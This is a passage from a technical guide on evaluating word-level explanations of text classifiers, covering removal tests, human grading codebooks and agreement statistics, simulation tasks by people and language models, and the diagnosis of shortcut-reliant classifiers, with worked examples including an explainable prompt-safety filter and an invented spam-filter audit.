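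Mihaila concedes part of this, describing ExpNet's output as explanations aligned with annotators' reasoning rather than ground truth, and acknowledging that they can inherit the annotators' biases. But replacing removal tests with human marks doesn't solve the problems of removal tests, because agreement with the marks doesn't show which words affected the classifier. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, attention agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked in film reviews (AUPRC 0.42 against 0.28), but removing LIME's words had a larger effect on the classifier (comprehensiveness 0.19 against 0.13).

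### LEG, a safety filter that marks its own words

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) present LEG, a filter that checks prompts before they reach a language model. They train its classifier and explainer together as one neural network with two outputs. The first labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe, and the second labels each word. The base version has 86 million parameters and the large version has 304 million.

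Training the second output requires labels for individual words, which Islam and Surdeanu obtained from GPT-4o-mini. For every prompt, they asked it why the prompt is considered safe and why it is considered unsafe. They used the answers only if both gave the correct label, even though one of the questions presupposed the wrong one. They then kept the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", these were "hack" and "steal personal data". This produced word labels for 66% of the prompts in AEGIS2.0, one of three collections in the study.

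One human expert then marked 50 test prompts from each collection. Kappa between the expert and GPT-4o-mini was 0.54 on AEGIS2.0, 0.55 on WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat, indicating moderate agreement. Many disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as "kill" versus "kill someone".

These are the word F1 scores, in per cent, for models trained and tested on AEGIS2.0:

| Method | Base | Large |
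|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31 | 32 |
| SHAP | 41 | 46 |
| Separate word labeller | 64 | 70 |
| LEG | 77 | 80 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the reference words in this test, and LEG was trained on words from the same source. For LIME and SHAP, Islam and Surdeanu used such labels only to tune a cutoff. LEG's lead of more than 30 points over these two methods therefore mainly shows that training on GPT-4o-mini's choices helps a model reproduce them. The separate word labeller had the same kind of training but did not learn to classify prompts, so LEG's lead of 10 to 13 points over it is better evidence that learning both tasks together helps.

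LIME and SHAP also explained a different classifier, one trained only to label prompts. That classifier may have relied on words that GPT-4o-mini did not choose, which could partly explain why LIME and SHAP scored low. If so, their explanations may have been accurate.

The expert's marks are a better test of plausibility. On AEGIS2.0, LEG's F1 against these marks was 60 for the base version and 66 for the large one, while GPT-4o-mini scored 53 when asked directly for unsafe words. LEG had therefore learned to do more than copy the answers of GPT-4o-mini, its teacher. On ToxicChat, the base version scored 36 and the large one 50, both below GPT-4o-mini's 51. The study reports no scores for LIME or SHAP on the expert's marks.

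Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness by masking the words that LEG had most confidently labelled unsafe and classifying the prompts again. The figures are F1 scores for finding unsafe prompts, with each model tested on the collection it was trained on.

| Words masked | Base, AEGIS2.0 | Large, AEGIS2.0 | Base, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Top one | 66.7 | 66.1 | 83.3 |
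| Top two | 52.0 | 50.3 | 80.5 |
| Top three | 40.4 | 37.8 | 77.0 |

On AEGIS2.0, the classifier clearly depended on these words. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered the score by only 10 points, so most decisions there stayed the same without them. Islam and Surdeanu nevertheless conclude that the test confirms LEG's explanations are faithful.

The test masks only the words LEG marked. Without a result for three random words, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from masking itself. Random words would also be an easy baseline to beat, because masking "hack" and "steal" should make any competent filter less certain, whether the words come from LEG, GPT-4o-mini or a fixed list of dangerous terms. LEG's two outputs share a network, but the one that labels the prompt never receives the word labels, so the design doesn't guarantee that the marked words are faithful.

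The study also does not show that LEG's explanations are more faithful than LIME's. Showing this would require running LIME on LEG's prompt classifier and masking the same number of LIME's top words. If masking LIME's top three words lowered the base model's F1 on AEGIS2.0 to 30, for example, those words would have mattered more to the model's decisions than LEG's, even if few of them matched the words GPT-4o-mini chose.

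Training on word labels may still improve the classifier. Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?". After training on WildGuardMix, the large version wrongly flagged 1.6% of them, compared with 6.4% for the same network trained without word labels. The base version wrongly flagged 5.6% with or without word labels.

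## Having people grade explanations

People can mark rationales without seeing an explanation. A team can instead show people the finished list and have them grade it, or give them a task the list should help with, such as guessing the classifier's decision. Grading measures plausibility and works best with a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning each grade. A task measures how useful the list is, but a useful list may not be faithful.

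### A codebook for ten words

Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024), in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, trained a classifier to label prompts for image generators appropriate or inappropriate. They then graded LIME's explanations for a random tenth of the test texts, which came in three versions: the full prompts, summaries by a small language model, and summaries by GPT-4o. Two reviewers worked independently and followed the same steps:

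1. Take the ten words with the largest weights, or all of them if there are fewer than ten.
2. Read the full text and count the words on the right side. A word with a weight towards "inappropriate" is right if it is inappropriate in this text, and a word with a weight towards "appropriate" is right if it is harmless there.
3. Convert the count to a percentage.
4. Grade the list poor if the result is under 50%, fair from 50% to under 80%, and high from 80%.

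In one prompt, a man leads a woman on a leash through a city. The classifier correctly labelled it inappropriate. But in LIME's explanation, "Today" counted most towards "inappropriate" and "leash" counted most towards "appropriate". Only four of the ten words were weighted in the right direction, so the list was poor. The second step matters here because "leash" would be harmless in a prompt about a dog. The grade alone doesn't show whether the problem lay with LIME or the classifier.

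### What the agreement and the percentages mean

The reviewers gave the same grade to 89% of the lists. Cohen's kappa was 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.94. These two figures are enough to work out how much agreement to expect by chance, c:

0.82 = (0.89 − c) / (1 − c), so c = 0.07/0.18 = 0.39

The published grades give the same answer. They are consistent with a total of 72 lists, of which 19 were graded poor, 38 fair and 15 high. Two people who assigned grades at random in these proportions would agree on a fraction (19/72)² + (38/72)² + (15/72)² = 0.39 of the lists. With an observed agreement of 0.89, the standard error of kappa is roughly √(0.89 × 0.11/72) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.06, which gives the published interval. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many lists.

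A kappa of 0.82 shows that two people can apply the codebook in the same way, but not that the codebook is good, since careful reviewers would also agree on how to apply bad rules. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between poor and high as no worse than one between poor and fair. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving partial credit for neighbouring grades. The counts themselves are also worth keeping, because counts of seven and eight correct words produce different grades even though they are closer than five and seven, which produce the same grade.

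Cooper and colleagues' percentages are easy to misread. They report that the full prompts had 47% of the poor grades, which doesn't mean that 47% of the full prompts' lists were poor. A tenth of the 235 test prompts is about 24, so each version's own rate can be estimated:

| Version | Published share of a grade | As a count | Share of the version's own 24 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | 47% of poor grades | 9 of 19 | 38% were poor |
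| Small model's summaries | 39% of fair grades | 15 of 38 | 63% were fair |
| GPT-4o's summaries | 40% of high grades | 6 of 15 | 25% were high |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that summaries lead to better explanations. Of the lists for full prompts, 9 of 24 were poor, compared with 10 of 48 for summaries. The difference is 17 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 39, so it could be due to chance. They also report that the two kinds of summary received 88% of the high grades. That can't be right if no version received more than 40%, because two versions could then have received at most 80%.

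### Would random words pass?

If a separate coin toss decides whether each of ten words falls on the right or wrong side, the probability that exactly k words are right is C(10, k)/1,024. The first row of this table gives the sum of these probabilities for each grade, and the other rows show what better explainers would get.

| Chance that each word is on the right side | Poor | Fair | High |
|---|---|---|---|
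| 50% | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | 7% | 93% |

The cut-off for a high grade works well, since few random lists reach it, but the cut-off for a fair grade doesn't. Coin tosses produce fair lists 57% of the time, and so does an explainer that gets 70% of the words right, so a fair grade doesn't help distinguish between them. Of the 72 lists in the study, 26% were poor, 53% fair and 21% high. That is better than chance, but 74% of lists being fair or better is less impressive when 62% of random ones would be. If fair grades started at seven correct words, only 17% of random lists would be fair or better.

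The high grade is easier to get on short texts. One summary in the study read "Van Gogh-style dragon painting." It has only five words, so four correct ones are enough for a high grade, and coin tosses would achieve that 19% of the time instead of 5%. Summaries are shorter than full prompts, so the comparison could favour them. A fairer codebook would set a separate cut-off for each list length or leave out texts with fewer than ten words.

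Coin tosses are also too weak a baseline for harmless prompts, which made up about 90% of the collection. Nearly every word in a harmless prompt is harmless, so an explainer that weighted every word towards "appropriate" would almost always get a high grade on them. Reporting the grades separately for each class would expose this.

Finally, the codebook doesn't account for the size of the weights. "Today" counts as one mistake in ten, although it had the largest weight towards the predicted class. Reviewers could add up the weights of the correct words and divide by the total weight, similar to how TOKI compares weights before labelling an explanation trustworthy or untrustworthy.

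### Other ways to assign a grade

In *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used a more lenient rule. Their classifier sorted reports of patient-safety incidents in a hospital's maternity units into seven types, such as problems with medication or equipment. For each of 126 test reports, two graduate students judged whether any of the words LIME highlighted was relevant to the predicted type. In a report labelled as a medication problem, LIME highlighted "ketorolac", "ibuprofen" and "doses", which are clearly relevant. In another, which the classifier correctly labelled as an equipment problem, it highlighted "our", "handle" and "or", which the researchers treat as irrelevant.

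After discussing their disagreements, the students accepted 93 of the 126 lists, or 74%, but a list needed only one relevant word to be accepted. If each word in a six-word list had a 20% chance of being relevant, 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% of such lists would be accepted. The rule also favours long lists. The students' kappa was 0.83, almost the same as in Cooper and colleagues' study, but chance agreement is higher here, at 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.61, because there were only two possible verdicts. The students must therefore have agreed on about 93% of the reports.

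Even this lenient rule helped to find errors. The classifier was right about 84% of the reports with a relevant word (78 of 93) and 52% of those without one (17 of 33). Rechecking only those 33 reports would find 16 of the classifier's 31 errors. The reviewers may have contributed to this gap, since they may have judged the words more strictly when they noticed that the predicted type was wrong.

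The grades "insufficient", "good" and "excellent" in Silva, Sbrana and colleagues (2023), *Developing and Assessing a Human-Understandable Metric for Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, sound like human verdicts, but a program assigns them. It works as follows:

1. For each word LIME lists, delete the word from the sentence and record the fall in the probability of the class.
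2. Average the falls for each word over the whole dataset, with separate lists for positive and negative words, and rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1.
3. Sort each list and cut it into four equal parts. Words in the lower two parts are insufficient, those in the third are good, and those in the top part are excellent.
4. Grade an explanation by its most important word, or by the average of its top two.

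Because the cut-offs are quartiles, half of the words on each list are insufficient by definition, even if they all matter to the classifier. The score is also an average over the dataset, so a word always gets the same grade, regardless of its effect in a particular sentence.

Silva and colleagues compared these grades with the opinions of 200 crowd workers on about 10,000 sentences in English and Portuguese. When the program used only the top word, it matched 82% to 94% of the explanations people had called good or excellent, but with two words it matched few of them. The paper illustrates why with an invented example in which LIME explains "I love this movie" by listing "love" (0.8) and "movie" (0.1). A person would probably call this explanation excellent, but the program grades it insufficient because the scores average 0.45. The percentages are recall, so a program that called everything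 excellent would score 100% for that grade.

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, asked 42 people for their impressions without a codebook. The participants saw four explanations of a film-review classifier's decision, rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 5, and chose the one they trusted most for another review. LIME had the lowest satisfaction score, 2.55, and received 2 of the 39 valid trust votes. The most trusted explanation, with 27 votes and a satisfaction score of 3.04, listed important words from a logistic regression that imitated the classifier on all reviews.

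LIME had still done well in the study's automatic test, where its weights had a correlation of 0.92 with the effects of changing the words. The explanation people preferred was also accurate in one sense, because the logistic regression behind it made the same decision as the classifier 99% of the time. But it showed words that mattered across reviews in general, and people seem to have trusted it because those words looked right for the subject. A developer can't use a satisfaction score to determine which explanation describes the classifier's decision on a particular text.

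### Designing the review

People grading explanations need to know what they are judging. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied explanations for a program that detects fake product reviews. Some participants took an explanation as a comment on the review, and others as an account of the program's reasoning. The vast majority also judged word highlighting negatively. Answers to "Is this a good explanation?" will mix the two interpretations. A clearer question is "Would these words be good reasons for calling this text spam?"

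Reviewers need to know the predicted class to grade an explanation, but they don't need to know it from the start. Someone who has just read "spam" will look for ways the words could indicate spam. It is better to show only the list of words first and record the reviewer's guess at the class, then reveal the text and the prediction for grading. The correct label and the name of the explainer should stay hidden throughout, since knowing either could influence the grade.

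Mixing in random lists shows how easily the reviewers are satisfied. Each random list should take the same number of words from the same kind of text and look exactly like a real one. If the reviewers accept 70% of LIME's lists and 40% of the random ones, the result to report is the 30-point gap. If they accept 65% of the random ones, the codebook is too lenient. Equal length matters because *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) found that when two explanations were about equally good, people preferred the one with more text. Participants also marked down fragments that ran awkwardly across the end of a sentence.

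The number of lists people need to grade depends on how precise the result must be. When about half of the lists pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is roughly ±20 percentage points with 24 lists, ±10 with 100 and ±5 with 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between explainers with pass rates of 60% and 70%, a team needs about 350 lists for each explainer. It usually needs fewer if both explain the same texts, because differences between texts then matter less.

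An "unclear" grade keeps reviewers from guessing. The word "today" is neither appropriate nor inappropriate in itself, and some texts are too ambiguous for anyone to say what a good reason would be. The results should include the number of unclear cases so that readers can see the pass rate with and without them. If 60 lists are acceptable, 20 are unacceptable and 20 are unclear, the pass rate is 60% of all lists but 75% of the clear ones.

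Both pairs of reviewers, for the prompts and for the hospital reports, settled their disputes by discussion. That is reasonable if they calculate kappa from the original grades, because grades agreed on after discussion are no longer independent. But the more senior or stubborn reviewer may win most of the arguments, so a third reviewer who hasn't heard them is a safer judge. With 8 disputes among 72 lists, the way they are settled can change any grade's share by at most about 11 percentage points. A trial run on about 20 lists usually shows which rules are vague, and the reviewers can rewrite those before grading new lists.

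### Guessing what the classifier decided

Grades depend on what reviewers think a good explanation looks like. Giving people a task with a right answer partly avoids this problem. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowd workers a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess the output of a small neural network. The network could be wrong, so a worker who classified the text without considering what the network would do would sometimes give the wrong answer.

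The texts were film reviews and the Christian and atheist newsgroup posts. Nguyen used up to 50 texts for each of four outcomes: correct and incorrect decisions for each class. Five workers judged each text with each explanation, giving 15,300 judgements in total. Workers first had to pass a quiz, and one in five of the later items was a test question with an obvious answer, such as a review in which only words like "brilliant" were highlighted. The instructions included cases where the classifier was wrong, so that workers would understand they were not doing ordinary labelling.

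For film reviews with ten highlighted words, these are the shares of correct guesses, with 5,000 altered texts for LIME:

| Classifier's decision | Random words | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct | 65% | 90% |
| Negative, correct | 48% | 90% |
| Positive, wrong | 58% | 85% |
| Negative, wrong | 36% | 75% |

The last row, where the classifier labelled positive reviews negative, is the most informative. Most workers guessed "positive" when the highlights were random, probably because the review was positive, but most guessed "negative" when the highlights came from LIME. An evaluation that uses only correct decisions would miss this difference. On correctly labelled posts of one newsgroup class, for example, people did slightly better with ten random words (66%) than with those chosen by deleting one word at a time (65%).

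Nguyen also tested whether worse explanations lower people's accuracy, by replacing some of the ten words with random ones. Across all judgements of film reviews, accuracy fell from 86% with no words replaced to 80% with two, 76% with four, 74% with six and 65% with eight. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for charts of data over time, with explanations that overlap with the true reason by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People see the explanations while they learn how the AI classifies charts, but not during the test, so their score reflects what they have learned about the AI rather than help from an explanation they can still see. A team could test lists of terms the same way.

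Human guesses agreed only loosely with removal tests. When LIME used 5,000 altered texts instead of 500, the share of words that had to be removed to change the decision on film reviews fell from 20% to 7%, and the workers' accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The two measures can therefore improve together when averaged over a dataset. But for individual film reviews, the correlation between AOPC comprehensiveness and the share of workers who guessed correctly was only 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the outcome. For correct decisions in one newsgroup class it was −0.16, so workers did slightly worse with explanations that scored better. A statistical model that combined AOPC with the classifier's confidence and the type of outcome explained only 13% of the variation in the workers' accuracy on film reviews.

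An explanation can be faithful by a removal test and still not help people guess the classifier's decision. In one example, the classifier confidently labelled a post from the atheist newsgroup as Christian. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary", "question" and "fill", and deleting a few of them changed the decision. All of these words were more common in the Christian group's posts, but a person has no way of knowing that about "fill". The workers saw that the post was about atheism and guessed the classifier's label wrong. Nguyen suggests also showing how often each word occurs in each class, or the words that counted against the decision.

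### Three tasks for three purposes

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni designed one task for each of three uses of an explanation. They tested nine methods on a convolutional neural network (CNN). The texts were positive and negative Amazon product reviews, and abstracts of articles in computer science, mathematics or physics.

1. Finding the worse classifier. People saw a text with the top three fragments from each of two classifiers that had made the same decision, and chose the more reasonable classifier. One of the two was deliberately worse, with an F1 of 0.81 instead of 0.90 on reviews.
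2. Justifying a decision. People saw only the top three fragments, without the text, and guessed its class. The classifier had given its decision a probability above 0.9.
3. Checking an uncertain decision. People saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and the fragments for and against, again without the text, and guessed the correct class. The highest probability was below 0.7.

A right answer scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5 in the same way. In the first two tasks, people could also state no preference, which scored 0. In the second task, the "right" answer was the class that the classifier had chosen. Each task used 100 texts from each collection, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Three crowd workers answered each question about reviews, and one graduate or postgraduate student answered each question about abstracts.

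These are average scores for four of the nine methods. LRP traces the classifier's output back through the network's layers to the words.

| Explanation | Task 1: reviews | Task 1: abstracts | Task 2: reviews | Task 2: abstracts | Task 3: reviews | Task 3: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
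| LIME (words) | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP (phrases) | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

LIME was the best of the nine methods at justifying decisions. It did almost as well when the classifier was wrong (0.64 on both collections), so its words supported whichever class the classifier had chosen. That is a good property in an explainer, but it also means that LIME can make a wrong decision look right. The random rows are needed to interpret the scores. Three random phrases from an abstract scored 0.29 because they often reveal the subject, while LRP scored 0.26 on abstracts when it listed single words.

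No method helped the workers spot the worse review classifier, and they hardly agreed with each other on that task. Ignoring their confidence ratings, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was about 0.05, compared with 0.37 for the second task and 0.50 for the third. When agreement is that low, a score near zero may mean that the question was too hard for the workers rather than that all nine explanations were equally bad.

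The third task shows why reviewers should not see the prediction too early. With LIME's words, people scored 0.50 on reviews the classifier had got right and −0.45 on those it had got wrong. With random words, they scored 0.53 and −0.43. They mostly accepted the displayed class, and LIME's words helped no more than random ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME also found convincing evidence against the decision, which left people undecided. LRP's phrases did better on abstracts, perhaps because phrases include some context. In one abstract that the classifier had labelled physics, LRP listed "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The participant recognised computer science and confidently chose the correct class.

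### Faster and more accurate labelling

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how well and how fast people label texts when an explanation highlights three words. Participants didn't know there was a classifier and never saw its predictions. For each text, the experiment randomly assigned a participant to see highlights from LIME, highlights from a simpler method called COVAR, or no highlights. COVAR picks words whose presence is associated with the predicted class across the test set.

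| Highlights | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: time | Book categories: correct | Book categories: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 8.9 s | 61.7% | 8.7 s |
| LIME | 81.7% | 7.2 s | 64.5% | 8.1 s |
| COVAR | 84.5% | 6.7 s | 65.9% | 8.1 s |

To combine accuracy and speed, Schmidt and Biessmann divide the information in an average answer by the time it takes. Suppose the two classes are equally common and people are right about a share p of each. An answer then carries this much information about the correct label:

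1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This measure is 0 bits for guessing and 1 bit for perfect answers. At 78% accuracy it is 0.24 bits, and dividing by 8.9 seconds gives about 0.027 bits per second. With COVAR it is 0.38 bits over 6.7 seconds, or about 0.057 bits per second. The claim that explanations more than doubled productivity is based on the published figures of 0.028 and 0.060. Workers labelled about a third more reviews per hour and made fewer mistakes, which is a real benefit but one that few managers would describe as doubled productivity.

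Highlighting by itself was not the cause. In a separate experiment with books, random highlights made this rate 4.5% lower than no highlights.

The same calculation can measure agreement with the classifier's predictions instead of with the correct labels. Schmidt and Biessmann divide this rate by the rate for the correct labels to get what they call a trust coefficient. If it is above 1, people's answers agree more with the classifier's predictions than with the correct labels, so people are copying its mistakes. On film reviews the coefficient was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR. COVAR, the explanation that helped people most, therefore also misled them most when the classifier was wrong, even though they never saw its prediction.

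COVAR's success is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful. COVAR can highlight a word that has no weight in the classifier, a logistic regression, if that word often appears alongside others that do have weight. Such a word could still help a person recognise the class.

### Letting a language model do the guessing

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the human readers with a program. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one model to predict another model's output from the text alone. For each explanation method, it also trains a separate model that receives both the text and an explanation. A method's score is the gain in accuracy over the text-only model. Each model that receives explanations gets the same number of distinct explanation tokens, so no method benefits from giving longer explanations.

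In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth used GPT-5-mini instead of people to predict models' answers. They studied three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answer questions about a passage, which is a different task from classification. GPT-5-mini saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It then repeated the prediction with an explanation of the first answer. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions and counted how many predictions exactly matched the model's answer.

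| Explanation of the first answer | Change in correct predictions (percentage points, range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Model's own justification, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single words were useless here. For example, a model was asked who patented a certain engine in 1805. It answered "Arthur Woolf", and the most important word was "Arthur". That word adds nothing to the answer and gives no hint about the next question. The result doesn't contradict Nguyen's, because in a film review a word like "hilarious" does point to the class that people have to guess.

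Explanations that quote a sentence may improve predictions partly by supplying missing text, since the published prompt for GPT-5-mini contains the questions and the first answer but not the passage. Hong and Roth checked this for one model with randomly chosen sentences. These raised correct predictions by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most important sentence, so the choice of sentence mattered. But when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead, the gain from the most important sentence fell to 3.9 points.

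The model's reasoning remained the most helpful explanation with either predictor. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit must have come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. An evaluator of text classifiers can run the same check by giving the reader an explanation from a different classifier. If the reader's guesses improve just as much, the explanation describes the text and not the classifier.

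Hong and Roth do not establish how closely a language model's predictions match what people would do with the same explanation. A team can check this on its own texts by also giving 100 of the items to people. If people and the language model rank the explainers the same way, the team can use the language model for the remaining thousands of items.

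## Telling a bad explanation from a bad classifier

When reviewers reject a list of terms, the explainer may have picked the wrong words, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier relies on bad evidence. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, warns that you can't tell which happened by looking at the explanation. The grades for the image prompt with "Today" and "leash" therefore didn't establish whether LIME or the classifier was at fault. A removal test on the same list can usually determine this.

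### The four cases

| Removal test | Reviewers | Likely diagnosis | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Accept | The classifier used sensible words | Try the same words in texts of the other class |
| Pass | Reject | The classifier used bad evidence | Find the cause in the training data and retrain |
| Fail | Accept | The explanation misleads | Withhold the list and repair the explainer |
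| Fail | Reject | The explainer failed, and the classifier is still unexamined | Repair the explainer, then test and grade again |

A list can pass both tests even when the classifier is faulty. A reviewer might accept "Muslims" as one of the reasons for calling an abusive post about Muslims toxic. But Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa, trained on a public collection of comments, treated words for demographic groups as signs of toxicity. Reviewers can detect this by running the classifier on harmless comments that contain the same words.

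An explanation's weights don't help distinguish a bad explanation from a bad classifier, because good and bad evidence appear in the same form. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays. The model relied partly on the markers that show left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanation showed this reliance in the same way as the model's reliance on cloudy areas of the lung. Accuracy figures won't expose a bad cue either if it goes with the correct label in every available dataset. Exposing it requires a case where the good and bad cues point to different labels.

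When reviewers accept a list that fails the removal test, the first step is to check for redundancy by deleting words of similar meaning, such as "awful" and "dreadful", together. If the list still fails, the remedy depends on the kind of error. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, distinguishes naming a feature that has no influence from omitting one that does. A listed word with no influence should be removed, while an omission requires a longer list or a new explanation of the text that remains after deleting the listed words.

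If many lists look right but fail, the explainer may hardly depend on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this with images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned numbers with random ones, or by training it on random labels. Some explanation methods produced much the same pictures as before. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many gave sensible-looking explanations of a handwritten zero for a network that could only guess, and that only two methods fully passed. LIME works from the classifier's output, so it should pass more easily, and a pass is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

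A list that fails both tests is not evidence against the classifier. The evaluator should check the surrogate's fit and the stability of the list, then see whether deleting any words changes the probability much. If no deletion does, the classifier may rely on something a list of words can't show, such as the length of the text.

### Repairing the classifier

Suppose reviewers reject "2019" in several faithful explanations from a spam filter, and it turns out that most of the spam in the training data dates from that year. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's program for finding and removing shortcuts, suggests three steps:

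1. Look at legitimate emails that contain "2019". If the filter labels 18 of 60 as spam (30%), compared with 12 of 400 legitimate emails without it (3%), the cue is suspect.
2. Rewrite emails to remove the cue but keep their meaning, and measure how far the probability of spam falls. This is needed because emails with "2019" may also share other features.
3. Form equal-sized groups of spam and legitimate emails with and without the cue, and use them to retrain the filter.

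The rewriting step also helps to separate bad evidence from good. None of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested this way on film reviews had a significant effect, but the classifier may still have used sentiment words, because a rewrite that keeps a review positive has to replace "superb" with other praise, which a good classifier will also recognise. If deleting a word lowers the probability but rewriting the text without it does not, the word is probably legitimate evidence. If both lower it, the word is more likely to be a shortcut. The rewrites need checking too, although 94 of a sample of 100 that the program had accepted kept the correct label.

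Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy on the public comments separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight demographic groups. Retraining only BERT's final layer raised the lowest of these 16 accuracies from 59% to 72%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The same retraining did not help on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, but a different training method raised BERT's accuracy on that task from 52% to 65% on a test designed so that shortcuts fail.

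The new classifier needs its own audit, even if its accuracy has barely changed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory explanations for the same input.

### An audit of 200 explanations

In this invented example, a team randomly samples 200 emails that its filter labelled spam and uses LIME to list six terms for each. The team counts a list as faithful if its comprehensiveness is at least 0.10 above the random baseline, and as plausible if reviewers consider at least four of the six terms good reasons for calling the email spam.

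| | Plausible | Not plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 118 | 34 | 152 |
| Not faithful | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

If human review were the only check, reviewers would accept 148 lists, of which 30 (20%) do not describe the classifier. The standard error of that share is √(0.20 × 0.80/148) = 0.033, so the 95% interval is roughly 14% to 27%. Reviewers would also reject 52 lists as explainer errors, although 34 of these accurately show that the classifier used bad evidence.

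The removal test alone would accept 152 lists and miss the bad evidence in those 34. The team should read the 34 together and count the terms that recur. If "2019" appears in 19 of them, one repair to the training data may fix the problem in more than half of them.

Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness in this audit. Of the plausible lists, 80% are faithful, but so are 65% of the implausible ones. If the two properties were unrelated, about 112 of the 200 lists would have both (0.76 × 0.74 × 200), and the audit found 118.

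The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the removal test's errors on individual texts. Suppose the test is wrong about 10% of faithful lists and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 19 of the 148 plausible lists were really unfaithful, the test would correctly fail about 17 of them and wrongly fail about 13 of the other 129, for a total of 30 failures. The true share of unfaithful lists would then be 13% instead of 20%. The team can roughly estimate these error rates by running a trial with planted tokens.

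### Moving the pass marks

The four counts depend on where the team draws the lines. These rows show how the same 200 lists might divide under other rules:

| Pass marks | Both | Faithful only | Plausible only | Neither | Unfaithful share of plausible lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.10 and four terms | 118 | 34 | 30 | 18 | 20% |
| Removal mark lowered to 0.05 | 130 | 40 | 18 | 12 | 12% |
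| Removal mark raised to 0.20 | 96 | 24 | 52 | 28 | 35% |
| Reviewers require five good terms | 90 | 62 | 20 | 28 | 18% |

Changing the removal mark moves the main result from 12% to 35%, a wider range than the confidence interval. A larger sample would narrow the interval but not this range. The stricter rule for reviewers barely changes the percentage, but it raises the number of lists that seem to show bad evidence from 34 to 62. Many of the extra 28 may contain four good terms and two odd ones, which is a weak reason to retrain the filter.

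The team should set its pass marks before it sees any results, and should also publish the counts for a lower and a higher mark. It should recheck lists that score close to a pass mark before anyone acts on them.

### Three logic traps

The audit assumes that removal tests can measure faithfulness. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Yiming Ju and colleagues argue that the usual ways of evaluating explanations all rely on faulty reasoning. They describe three logic traps and give an experiment for each.

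**People and classifiers may decide differently.** As "Posting" showed, disagreement with people doesn't prove an explanation wrong. Ju and colleagues showed how large the difference can be. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions and left only the passage and the possible answers, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. Picking at random among the four options would have matched in 25% of cases.

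Few people would expect to be able to answer without the question, so an accurate explanation of this model might well omit words that people think are essential. But the experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the questions, because more than a third of its answers changed, and in other cases the question and the passage may each have been enough to produce the same answer.

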